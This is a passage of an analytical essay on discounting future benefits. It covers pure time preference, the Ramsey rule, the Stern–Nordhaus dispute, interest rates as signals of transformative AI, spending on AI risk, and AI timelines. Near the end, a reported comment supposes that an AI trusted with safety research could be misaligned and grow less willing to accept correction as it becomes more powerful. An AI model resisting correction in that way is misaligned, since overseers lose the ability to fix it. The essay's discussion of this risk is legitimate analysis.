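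Mintz-Woo's view is compatible with most of what Parfit says, since both hold that a future person's well-being matters as much as anyone's. They disagree mainly about how to account for risk. Mintz-Woo's shortcut works for a climate policy that extinction would make irrelevant, but a planner can't use it for work that changes the chance of extinction, because the two policies being compared then no longer share the same 10 per cent chance. The shortcut also answers Broome's example about Caesar only for those who discount for risk. They can point out that people in Caesar's time were uncertain about the World Wars and we aren't, but someone with a pure time preference would have discounted those deaths even if she had been certain of them.

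### How much the present generation would have to give up

According to Mogensen, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that a zero rate, which gives later benefits the same weight as present ones, would require the present generation to save at least two-thirds of its income. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain".

The simplest growth model shows where such a figure can come from. If capital earns a constant return R, the best share of income to save is:

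(R − δ) / (η × R)

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to 1/η, so an η of 1.5 gives a saving rate of two-thirds. With a return of 5 per cent, adding Nordhaus's moderate 1.5 per cent rate of pure time preference lowers the saving rate only from 67 to 47 per cent, while raising η from 1.5 to 3 with no pure time preference lowers it to 33 per cent. Arrow's result therefore depends heavily on assumptions unrelated to pure time preference. Mogensen similarly says that economists can avoid requiring extreme sacrifices by assuming that extra consumption loses value faster, or by changing their assumptions about technical progress.

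The difficulty is greater when a benefit lasts forever. At a zero discount rate, one unit of good a year eventually outweighs any sacrifice. At 1.5 per cent, the endless stream is worth about 67 units today, so nobody would have to give up more than that for it. Mintz-Woo hopes that his much lower rate of 0.12 per cent will also prevent excessive demands, but at that rate the stream is worth about 830 units. Mogensen's weights never fall below 1/500, so the total still grows without limit. He accepts this and thinks that very large sacrifices may be required.

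Another economist, Tjalling Koopmans, pointed out that adding up well-being can't tell us which of two endless futures is better if each contains an infinite amount. In 1960 he showed that anyone who wants to rank all such futures, and accepts certain plausible axioms, has to discount later well-being. Broome rejects one of the axioms rather than accept discounting. A planner with a thirty-year horizon can ignore this dispute because every total she compares is finite.

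Arrow's objection is serious for a government deciding how much a society should save. It is weaker for someone who has already decided how much time or money to give and is choosing where to use it. Problems A and B take the same effort to solve, so working on B requires no bigger sacrifice. A planner who thinks morality is too demanding can limit how much she gives without pretending that later benefits are smaller.

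### If only people now alive count

Some people reject longtermism without any pure time preference. They hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, that we should benefit the people who exist and have no comparable reason to bring more people into existence. In its narrowest form, only people now alive count. This form gives full weight to a treatment that a living twenty-year-old will need in 2066, but none to the same treatment for someone born in 2030. Most people now alive will still be alive in thirty years and almost none in 120, so this form supports a horizon of decades unless people start living much longer.

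Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The condition is ageing and death, and the risk is that superintelligence kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

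Suppose, using invented numbers, that people now alive can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, or 1,000 years if it arrives and goes well. If it goes badly, they die at once. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 96 per cent, because a 4 per cent chance of 1,000 years gives an expected 40 years. In the simplest of Bostrom's models the threshold is 97 per cent, but he has warned readers not to treat that as an acceptable risk, because the model leaves out much that matters.

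Some factors it leaves out make a large difference. In the invented example, the break-even risk falls from 96 to 80 per cent if the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length. If people instead discount their own later years, the break-even risk falls to about 67 per cent with a discount rate of 1 per cent, and to about 31 per cent with a rate of 3 per cent. Giving less weight to the future is therefore a reason for more caution here, because the gamble risks the next few decades for the sake of later centuries.

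Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety research, discounting, differences in quality of life, and the declining value of extra years. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving priority to the worst off favours moving even faster. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

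A rough calculation suggests that a pause could be worthwhile but would be short. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, waiting a year saves more people alive today than it loses only if the risk falls by more than about 0.6 percentage points in that year. Safety researchers might reduce the risk that quickly for a while once they can test the finished system, but progress would eventually slow. None of this supports a two-year cut-off, because nearly all the benefit that justifies the gamble comes from years of life long after 2028.

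The result depends above all on the assumption that only the welfare of existing people matters. If everyone now alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily to old age, this kind of calculation would show no loss, though most people would call that a catastrophe. Critics on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom posted the paper, therefore objected that indifference to extinction is a controversial moral premise and that he should have stressed how strongly his conclusions depend on it. He answered that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

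Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his final view. In a preface, he says he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too, but left that out because the paper was already so long. In the comments on the paper, he says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also accepts that existing people want their children to have happy lives, which favours waiting longer, though a wish to save their parents favours haste.

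Living people also want humanity to continue, so even someone who counts only living people has a reason to include that preference. If each person in the invented example regards human extinction as a loss equal to 1,000 years of their own life, on top of their own death, the break-even risk falls from 96 to 48 per cent. At 9,000 years, it falls to just under 10 per cent.

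## Discounting for future wealth and investment returns

Economists give two reasons to discount a payment due in 2056, even for a planner who rejects pure time preference and considers people in 2056 as important as people today. First, people in 2056 will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for someone today. Second, a dollar invested today earns a return, so it can buy more in 2056 than it buys now.

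### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula, which comes from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving, adds an allowance for growing wealth to the rate of pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. η is how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in the previous section's saving formula. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

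Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the rule with δ at 1 per cent and η at 1. If consumption grows by 1 per cent a year, the discount rate is 1 + (1 × 1) = 2 per cent, close to what rich countries have seen recently. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, the rate is 1 + (1 × 30) = 31 per cent. A benefit of $100 that arrives in ten years counts as $82 at the first rate and about $7 at the second. The second value is much lower because ten years of 30 per cent growth would make people nearly fourteen times as rich, and $100 would mean little to them.

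Even at a discount rate of 31 per cent, a benefit three years away keeps 44 per cent of its value. The high rate also applies only to years when the economy is growing that fast, so someone who expects the boom to start in 2036 should use an ordinary rate until then.

Discounting for growth also assumes that the growth reaches the people a project would help. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, lists the assumptions behind the growth term, among them that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount. He imagines giving a unit of consumption to someone living either fifty or a hundred years from now, who in both cases is half as rich as the giver. With η at 1, the gift is worth twice as much to either recipient as to the giver. Expressed as a yearly discount rate, this is minus 1.4 per cent for the first recipient and minus 0.7 per cent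 for the second, although the two gifts do the same good. The gift's value depends on the recipient's income, and the date is useful only as a rough guide to that income. If AI made shareholders rich and left office workers poorer, a planner who wanted to help those workers would have no reason to discount for average growth.

An η of 2, which Tarsney calls fairly standard, also implies that, among people alive today, a dollar does a hundred times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income. He observes that people who discount the future on these grounds are rarely eager to apply the same reasoning to today's poor.

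### Why wealth doesn't make deaths matter less

The growth term is about small changes in ordinary consumption. Tarsney shows why it doesn't carry over to deaths by comparing three lives:

| | Consumption per year | Well-being per year | Length of life | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $50,000 | 100 | 100 years | 10,000 |
| Poorer life | $40,000 | 90 | 100 years | 9,000 |
| Shorter life | $50,000 | 100 | 80 years | 8,000 |

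The poorer life and the shorter one each involve $1 million less consumption than the baseline, but the shorter one loses twice as much well-being. A person who has to cut her spending gives up the things she values least, but if she dies twenty years early, she loses all the good in those years. The loss from an early death also does not shrink as societies grow richer. Tarsney points out that as people get richer, they become willing to give up more for a longer life, and the death of someone they love hurts them no less.

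He makes a similar argument about wilderness and endangered species, which have no good substitutes and which people can't produce more of just because they can pay more. Political freedoms seem to belong in the same group. For example, being able to buy more goods doesn't compensate a woman for being unable to challenge an automated decision to deny her a visa.

The formula fits extinction even less well, because nobody would be left to enjoy the extra wealth. Tarsney thinks that if a discount for growing wealth made any practical difference to how a planner judged extinction risk, the planner would know at once that the rate was too high.

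This affects the earlier comparison between the faulty benefits program (Problem A) and the gap in the law (Problem B), where a discount rate of 1 per cent removed B's lead. If B's harm is that people can't recover small sums, and those people will be richer later, some discount is fair. If the harm is mainly that people are powerless against an official decision, growth is no reason to discount it, and B keeps its lead.

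Tarsney would go further and drop the single discount rate for climate policy. He would have governments list five things separately: ordinary consumption, irreplaceable environmental goods, burdens on the worst off, deaths, and the risk of global catastrophe. They would then argue openly about how to weigh them. This makes the moral choices visible, but a minister with one budget still has to decide how much money to spend per death prevented.

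### When it is better to invest and wait

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose a repair will cost $1 million in 2056, but an engineer could make it unnecessary today for $300,000. If the owner instead invests the $300,000 at a real return of 5 per cent a year, it will grow to about $1.3 million in thirty years, enough to pay for the repair and leave about $300,000. Patient philanthropy, discussed earlier, applies this reasoning to charity.

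Waiting is better only if the repair can be bought in 2056, its price rises more slowly than the investment grows, and somebody sets the money aside and leaves it invested. If a government cancels a flood defence because investing the money would yield more, but then spends the savings on a tax cut, future generations get neither the defence nor the fund.

The first condition fails for many of the goods in earlier sections. No sum of money in 2040 will buy measurements of ageing that nobody took in 2020, or bring back a person who has died. Later spending might still replace an entrenched technical standard, but at many times the original price. Parfit also noted, in the essay on energy policy discussed in the previous section, that some benefits can't be reinvested. For example, people who enjoy a landscape early can't earn interest on that enjoyment as they could on $1,000.

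Tarsney adds that nobody needs a discount rate to account for opportunity cost. A planner can list "invest the money and spend it later" as an option and compare its results with those of the other projects. This takes more work than applying a rate, but it forces her to say what the invested money would eventually buy.

### Stern, Nordhaus and climate policy

The best-known dispute over these numbers began with the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the growth term as well as pure time preference.

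| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% |

Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $25 today at Stern's discount rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's. Stern called for strong action at once, at a cost of around 1 per cent of world output a year, while Nordhaus recommended a carbon tax that would start low and rise over the century. When Nordhaus put Stern's low rate into his own model, the recommended near-term tax rose about tenfold, so the discount rate accounted for much of their disagreement.

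Philosophers have concentrated on δ, but it explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The other 2.7 come from the growth term. Someone who shared Stern's view of future people but accepted Nordhaus's figures for η and growth would discount at 4.1 per cent a year, and a benefit delayed by a century would still lose about 98 per cent of its value.

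Nordhaus and Stern also disagreed about how to choose the discounting parameters. Nordhaus chose his so that the model would match the returns people earn on investments. He reasoned that if a carbon policy returns 2 per cent and factories return 5.5, society can do more for its descendants by building factories. Stern chose his on ethical grounds, and replied that market returns reflect how people trade off their own consumption and are a poor guide to what one generation owes another. Nordhaus's argument is strong if climate change mainly reduces ordinary consumption and the factories are actually built. It is weaker if the main harms are deaths and ruined ecosystems, because richer descendants couldn't use the returns to undo them.

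### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Nobody knows what growth or investment returns will be over the next century. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty should lower the discount rate for distant effects, because planners should average the weights that different rates produce rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 7 per cent, and will never change. The average rate is 4 per cent. The last column of the table gives the single yearly rate that would produce the average of the two weights.

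| Years until the benefit | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.742 | 0.131 | 0.437 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |

If the annual discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, a benefit a century away keeps an average of 18.5 per cent of its value, more than nine times what it would keep at a flat 4 per cent. Almost all of that average comes from the 1 per cent case. Over longer periods, the effective rate approaches 1 per cent.

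The argument depends on the uncertainty lasting. If a new rate were drawn every year, good and bad years would largely cancel out and the effective rate would stay near 4 per cent. But Christian Gollier, another economist, found that if a planner averages what an investment will be worth in a hundred years, instead of averaging present values, the 7 per cent case dominates and the effective rate rises over time. He and Weitzman later agreed that the two methods give the same answer once the planner allows for how much an extra dollar is worth in each case, and that the effective rate then falls over time.

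Tarsney reports two extensions of the idea. Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued that when growth is uncertain, the long-run rate converges on the rate for the most pessimistic scenario. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber added inequality and concluded that the rate converges on the one suited to the poorest beneficiaries in the worst scenario. Tarsney accepts both results but thinks they show that the discount rate is no longer useful. Hundreds of millions of people already live close to the minimum, so the date no longer matters because the worst case for the poorest is about the same in 50 years as in 150.

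### Rates that governments use

The British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public projects, combines the Ramsey rule with a falling discount rate. In the 2022 edition, the rate for the first thirty years was 3.5 per cent, made up of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic risk and 2 for growth, with η at 1. The rate was then 3 per cent until year 75 and 2.5 per cent until year 125, and it fell in further steps to 1 per cent after three centuries. The allowance for catastrophic risk covers both disasters and technological advances that make a project obsolete.

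The Treasury set a separate rate of 1.5 per cent for risks to health and life. This rate leaves out the growth term for essentially the reason Tarsney gives. Discounted over thirty years, a sum of money kept 36 per cent of its weight and a year of healthy life kept 64 per cent.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should analyse major regulations. The 2003 version told them to report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate reflected what savers earned on government debt, and the higher one the average pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2 per cent in November 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. A benefit thirty years away keeps 55 per cent of its weight at a rate of 2 per cent, 41 per cent at 3 per cent, and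 13 per cent at 7 per cent.

### Do interest rates show when investors expect transformative AI?

If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If they expect to die soon, they also have little reason to save. Chow and colleagues conclude that either prospect should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth might raise them while the risk of extinction would lower them.

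In the forum post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Their later paper tests the link between growth and interest rates on past data, using inflation-linked bonds from countries including the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and long-term forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher real rates went with higher expected growth, and higher growth tended to follow. But the data cover ordinary variations in growth, and the main analysis excludes cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although most of the results held with those cases included. Extending the pattern to growth of 30 per cent therefore requires trust in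 the theory.

The theory has exceptions, which its proponents acknowledge. One is uncertainty, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. If growth is lognormally distributed and η is 1, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by half the variance of growth. News that raised expected growth from 1 to 3 per cent would normally raise the rate from 2 to 4 per cent. If it also raised the standard deviation of growth to 25 percentage points, the deduction would be about 3.1 points, and the rate would fall to 0.9 per cent. Another exception is new goods. If AI produces things that people want very much and can't buy now, such as an effective treatment for ageing, money may stay valuable however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

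Weitzman's arithmetic also implies that low interest rates are poor evidence that investors consider the chance of transformative AI within thirty years negligible, though they are good evidence that investors don't think it likely. A thirty-year bond becomes nearly worthless to its owner if everyone dies or becomes extremely rich before it pays out. If investors give that a 10 per cent chance, they will pay 10 per cent less for the bond, but over thirty years this raises a 2 per cent yield only to about 2.4 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would raise it to about 4.4 per cent.

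In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but, in his view, within the normal range. He thinks a rate at this level rules out confident expectations of 10 or 30 per cent growth in the near future, but says an expected rise in growth to 5 per cent would be hard to detect. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to forecasts of AI. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, writes that this spending pushes rates up, although weaker housing investment is offsetting it for now.

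*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around the dates of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the simple theory predicts that yields should rise on news of faster progress. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. The change around the other 13 was small and statistically insignificant.

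In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, which they admit seems surprisingly large. They also discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds get poorer. The gains may go to wealthy households, who save more. Or faster growth may make government debt safer, though the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

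Their data don't show which of these explanations is right. The sample is also so small that removing certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant. But if good news about AI can lower yields, a planner can't treat a low interest rate as proof that investors expect nothing unusual.

### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a high figure while giving future generations no weight. The case for such spending may therefore hold even for people who heavily discount the distant future.

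He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head of about $85,000. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up roughly 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

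How much to spend also depends on how far money lowers the risk. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

(effectiveness of spending) × (size of the risk) × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which would justify spending about 1.8 per cent of output.

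In the full calculation, Jones assumes a one-time 1 per cent chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. He also assumes that people discount the future at about 1 per cent a year. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is only 0.5 per cent. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average is above 8 per cent, and most combinations justify at least 1 per cent, or about $850 a year for each American.

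The discount rate matters less here than in the climate dispute, because the people at risk are alive now and the danger is only a decade away. If we replace Jones's 1 per cent with the American government's 7 per cent and leave the value of a life unchanged, the best spending falls from 15.8 to about 9.6 per cent.

The result is much more sensitive to the effectiveness of spending, about which there is hardly any evidence. In Jones's formula, the best amount to spend falls to zero if spending a full year's output would remove less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk, or if the risk itself is below about 0.24 per cent. He acknowledges that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the methods are ineffective.

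The model also treats society as a single person who pays the whole cost and gets the whole benefit. But a country that spends 5 per cent of its output on AI safety also protects everyone else for free, and remains exposed to whatever other countries build. No government could spend 15 per cent of national output on safety research next year, because there aren't enough researchers. Jones assumes that people will develop AI, so his calculation leaves out the option of developing it more slowly. In earlier work he asked what risk would be worth taking to have AI at all, and found that it could be fairly large if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

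These are good reasons to doubt any exact percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that present spending is too low. Jones says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that society invests far too little in AI safety, even with fairly conservative assumptions.

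Shulman and Thornley draw a political conclusion from calculations of this kind. If protecting the distant future were the only argument for preventing catastrophes, it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and democratic governments couldn't act on it. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to roads and medicines, supports spending much more on prevention than they do now, and voters wouldn't have to accept longtermism.

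## When transformative AI may arrive before the work pays off

People usually discount later benefits by a few per cent a year to account for growing wealth and investment returns. Many people who work on AI have a simpler reason for a short horizon. If AI transforms the world in 2029, a project that would have produced results in 2031 may be worthless. This is the best practical argument for keeping to short projects, since someone can accept it and still care about 2056 as much as about next year.

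In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz (2025) argued that people working on AI safety should heavily discount plans that rely on several years of work. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently said they expected AGI within three years, and nearly everyone he knew who had expected it later had moved towards less than five years. His example was a plan that depends on very strong protection against the theft of AI models, if that protection is five or more years away. He added that people should also stay prepared for AGI to arrive later.

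One reader replied that the discount should match the chance that AGI comes first. Someone who gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 should take only 25 per cent off the value of a plan expected to produce results in 2040. The reader thought a better reason to drop the security plan was that governments probably move too slowly to carry it out. That objection is about tractability, and it would apply even if AGI were a century away.

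### From a timeline to a discount

The reader's rule is the simplest case of a more general formula. Let v be what a project would be worth if it paid off in time, and let S(t) be the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived within the t years the project needs. Let k be the share of v that would be left if AI came first. Then:

value = v × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × k]

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord estimates a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years he thinks a book needs, so S(5) is 0.8. If a late book is worthless, k is 0 and the project keeps 80 per cent of its value. He used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

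Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI sooner. Ord reports that his median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, which was four years away, so S(4) is 0.5.

| Share of value left if AI comes first (k) | Ord's five-year book, S = 0.8 | A four-year project, S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 55% |
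| 0.5 | 90% | 75% |

When k is 0, the five-year book is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that pays off at once. The four-year project has to do more than twice as much good. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

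The chance that transformative AI arrives before the work pays off acts much like the discount rates in the previous sections. Losing 20 per cent of the work's expected value over five years is equivalent to a rate of about 4.6 per cent a year, which is within the range governments use. Losing half over four years is equivalent to about 19 per cent a year, which governments would not use for a road or a dam.

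The formula assumes the whole benefit arrives in year t, so if the benefit is spread over several years, each year's share needs its own survival probability. The identification standard from the first section does one unit of good a year from 2029 to 2056, or 28 units in total. If transformative AI would make the standard useless and has the same chance of arriving every year, the standard's expected value falls to about 14 units using the yearly chance that matches Ord's figure, and to under 4 using the chance that matches Kokotajlo's. Real forecasts have long tails, so the second value is probably too low, but a fast timeline clearly reduces the value of a lasting benefit much more than that of a one-time benefit.

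None of this produces a two-year cut-off, which would require certainty that AI will arrive just after two years. A planner who thinks transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within fifteen months should also discount an effect in month 23, even though it falls before the cut-off.

### Fast and slow forecasts

In November 2026 some forecasters began to predict much faster AI progress. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

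Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters responded within days. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought the group's dates forward only slightly. Then Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report.

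People inside AI companies have given similar dates. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) covers a forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The same outlet's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* covers one by Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

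Other forecasts put transformative AI much later. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Lee (2026) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and practised forecasters, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score AGI 2027 predictions.

| Forecaster | Forecast made or cited | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, if nobody slows development |
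| Tao Lin | 2026 | AI as good as the best human expert in almost every field | About the end of 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
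| Ege Erdil | March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues require at least as much skill as the panel does, yet they think AI may well reach that level more than twenty years sooner. Some predictions have no definition. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without specifying what would count, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true.

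A planner has reasons to distrust the forecasts at both ends of the table. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason not to rely on the panel's median alone, but eighteen months of faster progress can't establish when AI will do all of somebody's job.

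Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best case for slower progress. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter tasks in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released comparable figures. METR's report is about Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The two sides therefore rely largely on evidence from different companies, and outsiders can't check the part of METR's work that matters most for predicting what happens next.

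Company leaders' statements also need careful reading. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his more urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously.

A planner who can't tell which forecaster is right should average their survival probabilities, as Weitzman averaged the weights from different discount rates. If she gives equal credence to Ord, for whom S(5) is 0.8, and to an imagined fast forecaster, for whom it is 0.2, her own S(5) is 0.5. A five-year project then has to do more than twice as much good as an immediate one, compared with 1.25 times under Ord's forecast and five times under the fast one. Many slow projects would fail that test, but one that might found a new field could pass.

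Ord goes further and argues that disagreement among experts is a reason for everyone to hold a broad distribution over arrival dates. The three 2023 forecasts he compares, including Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, had very different medians but overlapped a great deal. He thinks giving a single date such as 2030 misleads almost everyone, because people take "four years" to mean three to five. Kokotajlo's distribution in March ran from 2027 to after 2050, with a 1 in 5 chance that AI would arrive outside that range.

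### How much of an unfinished project would survive

So far k has mostly been zero. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people can hand unfinished research to AI researchers, which would make k well above zero for some kinds of theory. The reader who put the loss at about tenfold was in effect estimating k at about 0.1.

This disagreement matters more the sooner someone expects AI. With S at 0.8, raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 increases a project's value from 82 to 90 per cent of v. With S at 0.2, the same change increases it from 28 to 60 per cent. Someone with very short timelines can therefore defend slow research only by arguing that the hand-off would preserve much of its value.

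The hand-off works only if the AIs doing the research are trustworthy enough to continue the work, somebody who controls them chooses to pursue it, and what people wrote beforehand improves the result. If each condition has an even chance of being met given the ones before it, k is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the tenfold guess isn't especially pessimistic.

Trust is the hardest of the three. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that the AI we would want to help with the research is itself misaligned, and becomes less willing to accept correction as it becomes more powerful. If so, the plan requires a solution to the problem it is supposed to solve. Nesov's point that people without an agenda must trust the AI even more shows only that some preparation is better than none. Another commenter suggested preparing a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work. Verification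 is easiest where a machine can check each step of a proof. It is much harder in the basic theory of agents that Nesov mostly has in mind, where much of the work is finding the right concepts.

Whether anyone would pursue the work depends on who has the computing power. The earlier reply to this worry was that outside researchers can use public models nearly as good as the companies' own. But a company whose models can automate research may prefer to spend its computing power on its own projects. Companies might also stop selling their best models once these become too useful for cyberwarfare, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress is accelerating, public models that lag by 90 days could end up as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years later. The defenders answer that several companies have plenty of computing power and only one needs to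 sell access.

A researcher who is counting on the hand-off should work differently from one who expects to finish. One commenter advised researchers to win agreement that the research is worth doing and to earn the credentials needed to supervise AI agents. Projects that need a lot of engineering can wait until AI has made engineering cheap. A theorist who spends the next three years on a notation that nobody else can read might do brilliant work, but her k would be close to zero.

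k is also low for a half-written book, because its value depends on readers having time to act on it. A student halfway through a doctorate in AI safety may keep more of the value of her work, since she can use what she has learned if she leaves early.

### Where the same work would do the most good

The survival formula assumes that a finished project is worth the same whenever AI arrives. In practice, an hour of work on AI safety might do far more good if AI comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2045, or far less. Leverage is the expected impact of a piece of work if a given timeline turns out to be the true one. To find the overall expected impact, we multiply the probability of each arrival period by the leverage in that period and add the results:

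expected impact = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

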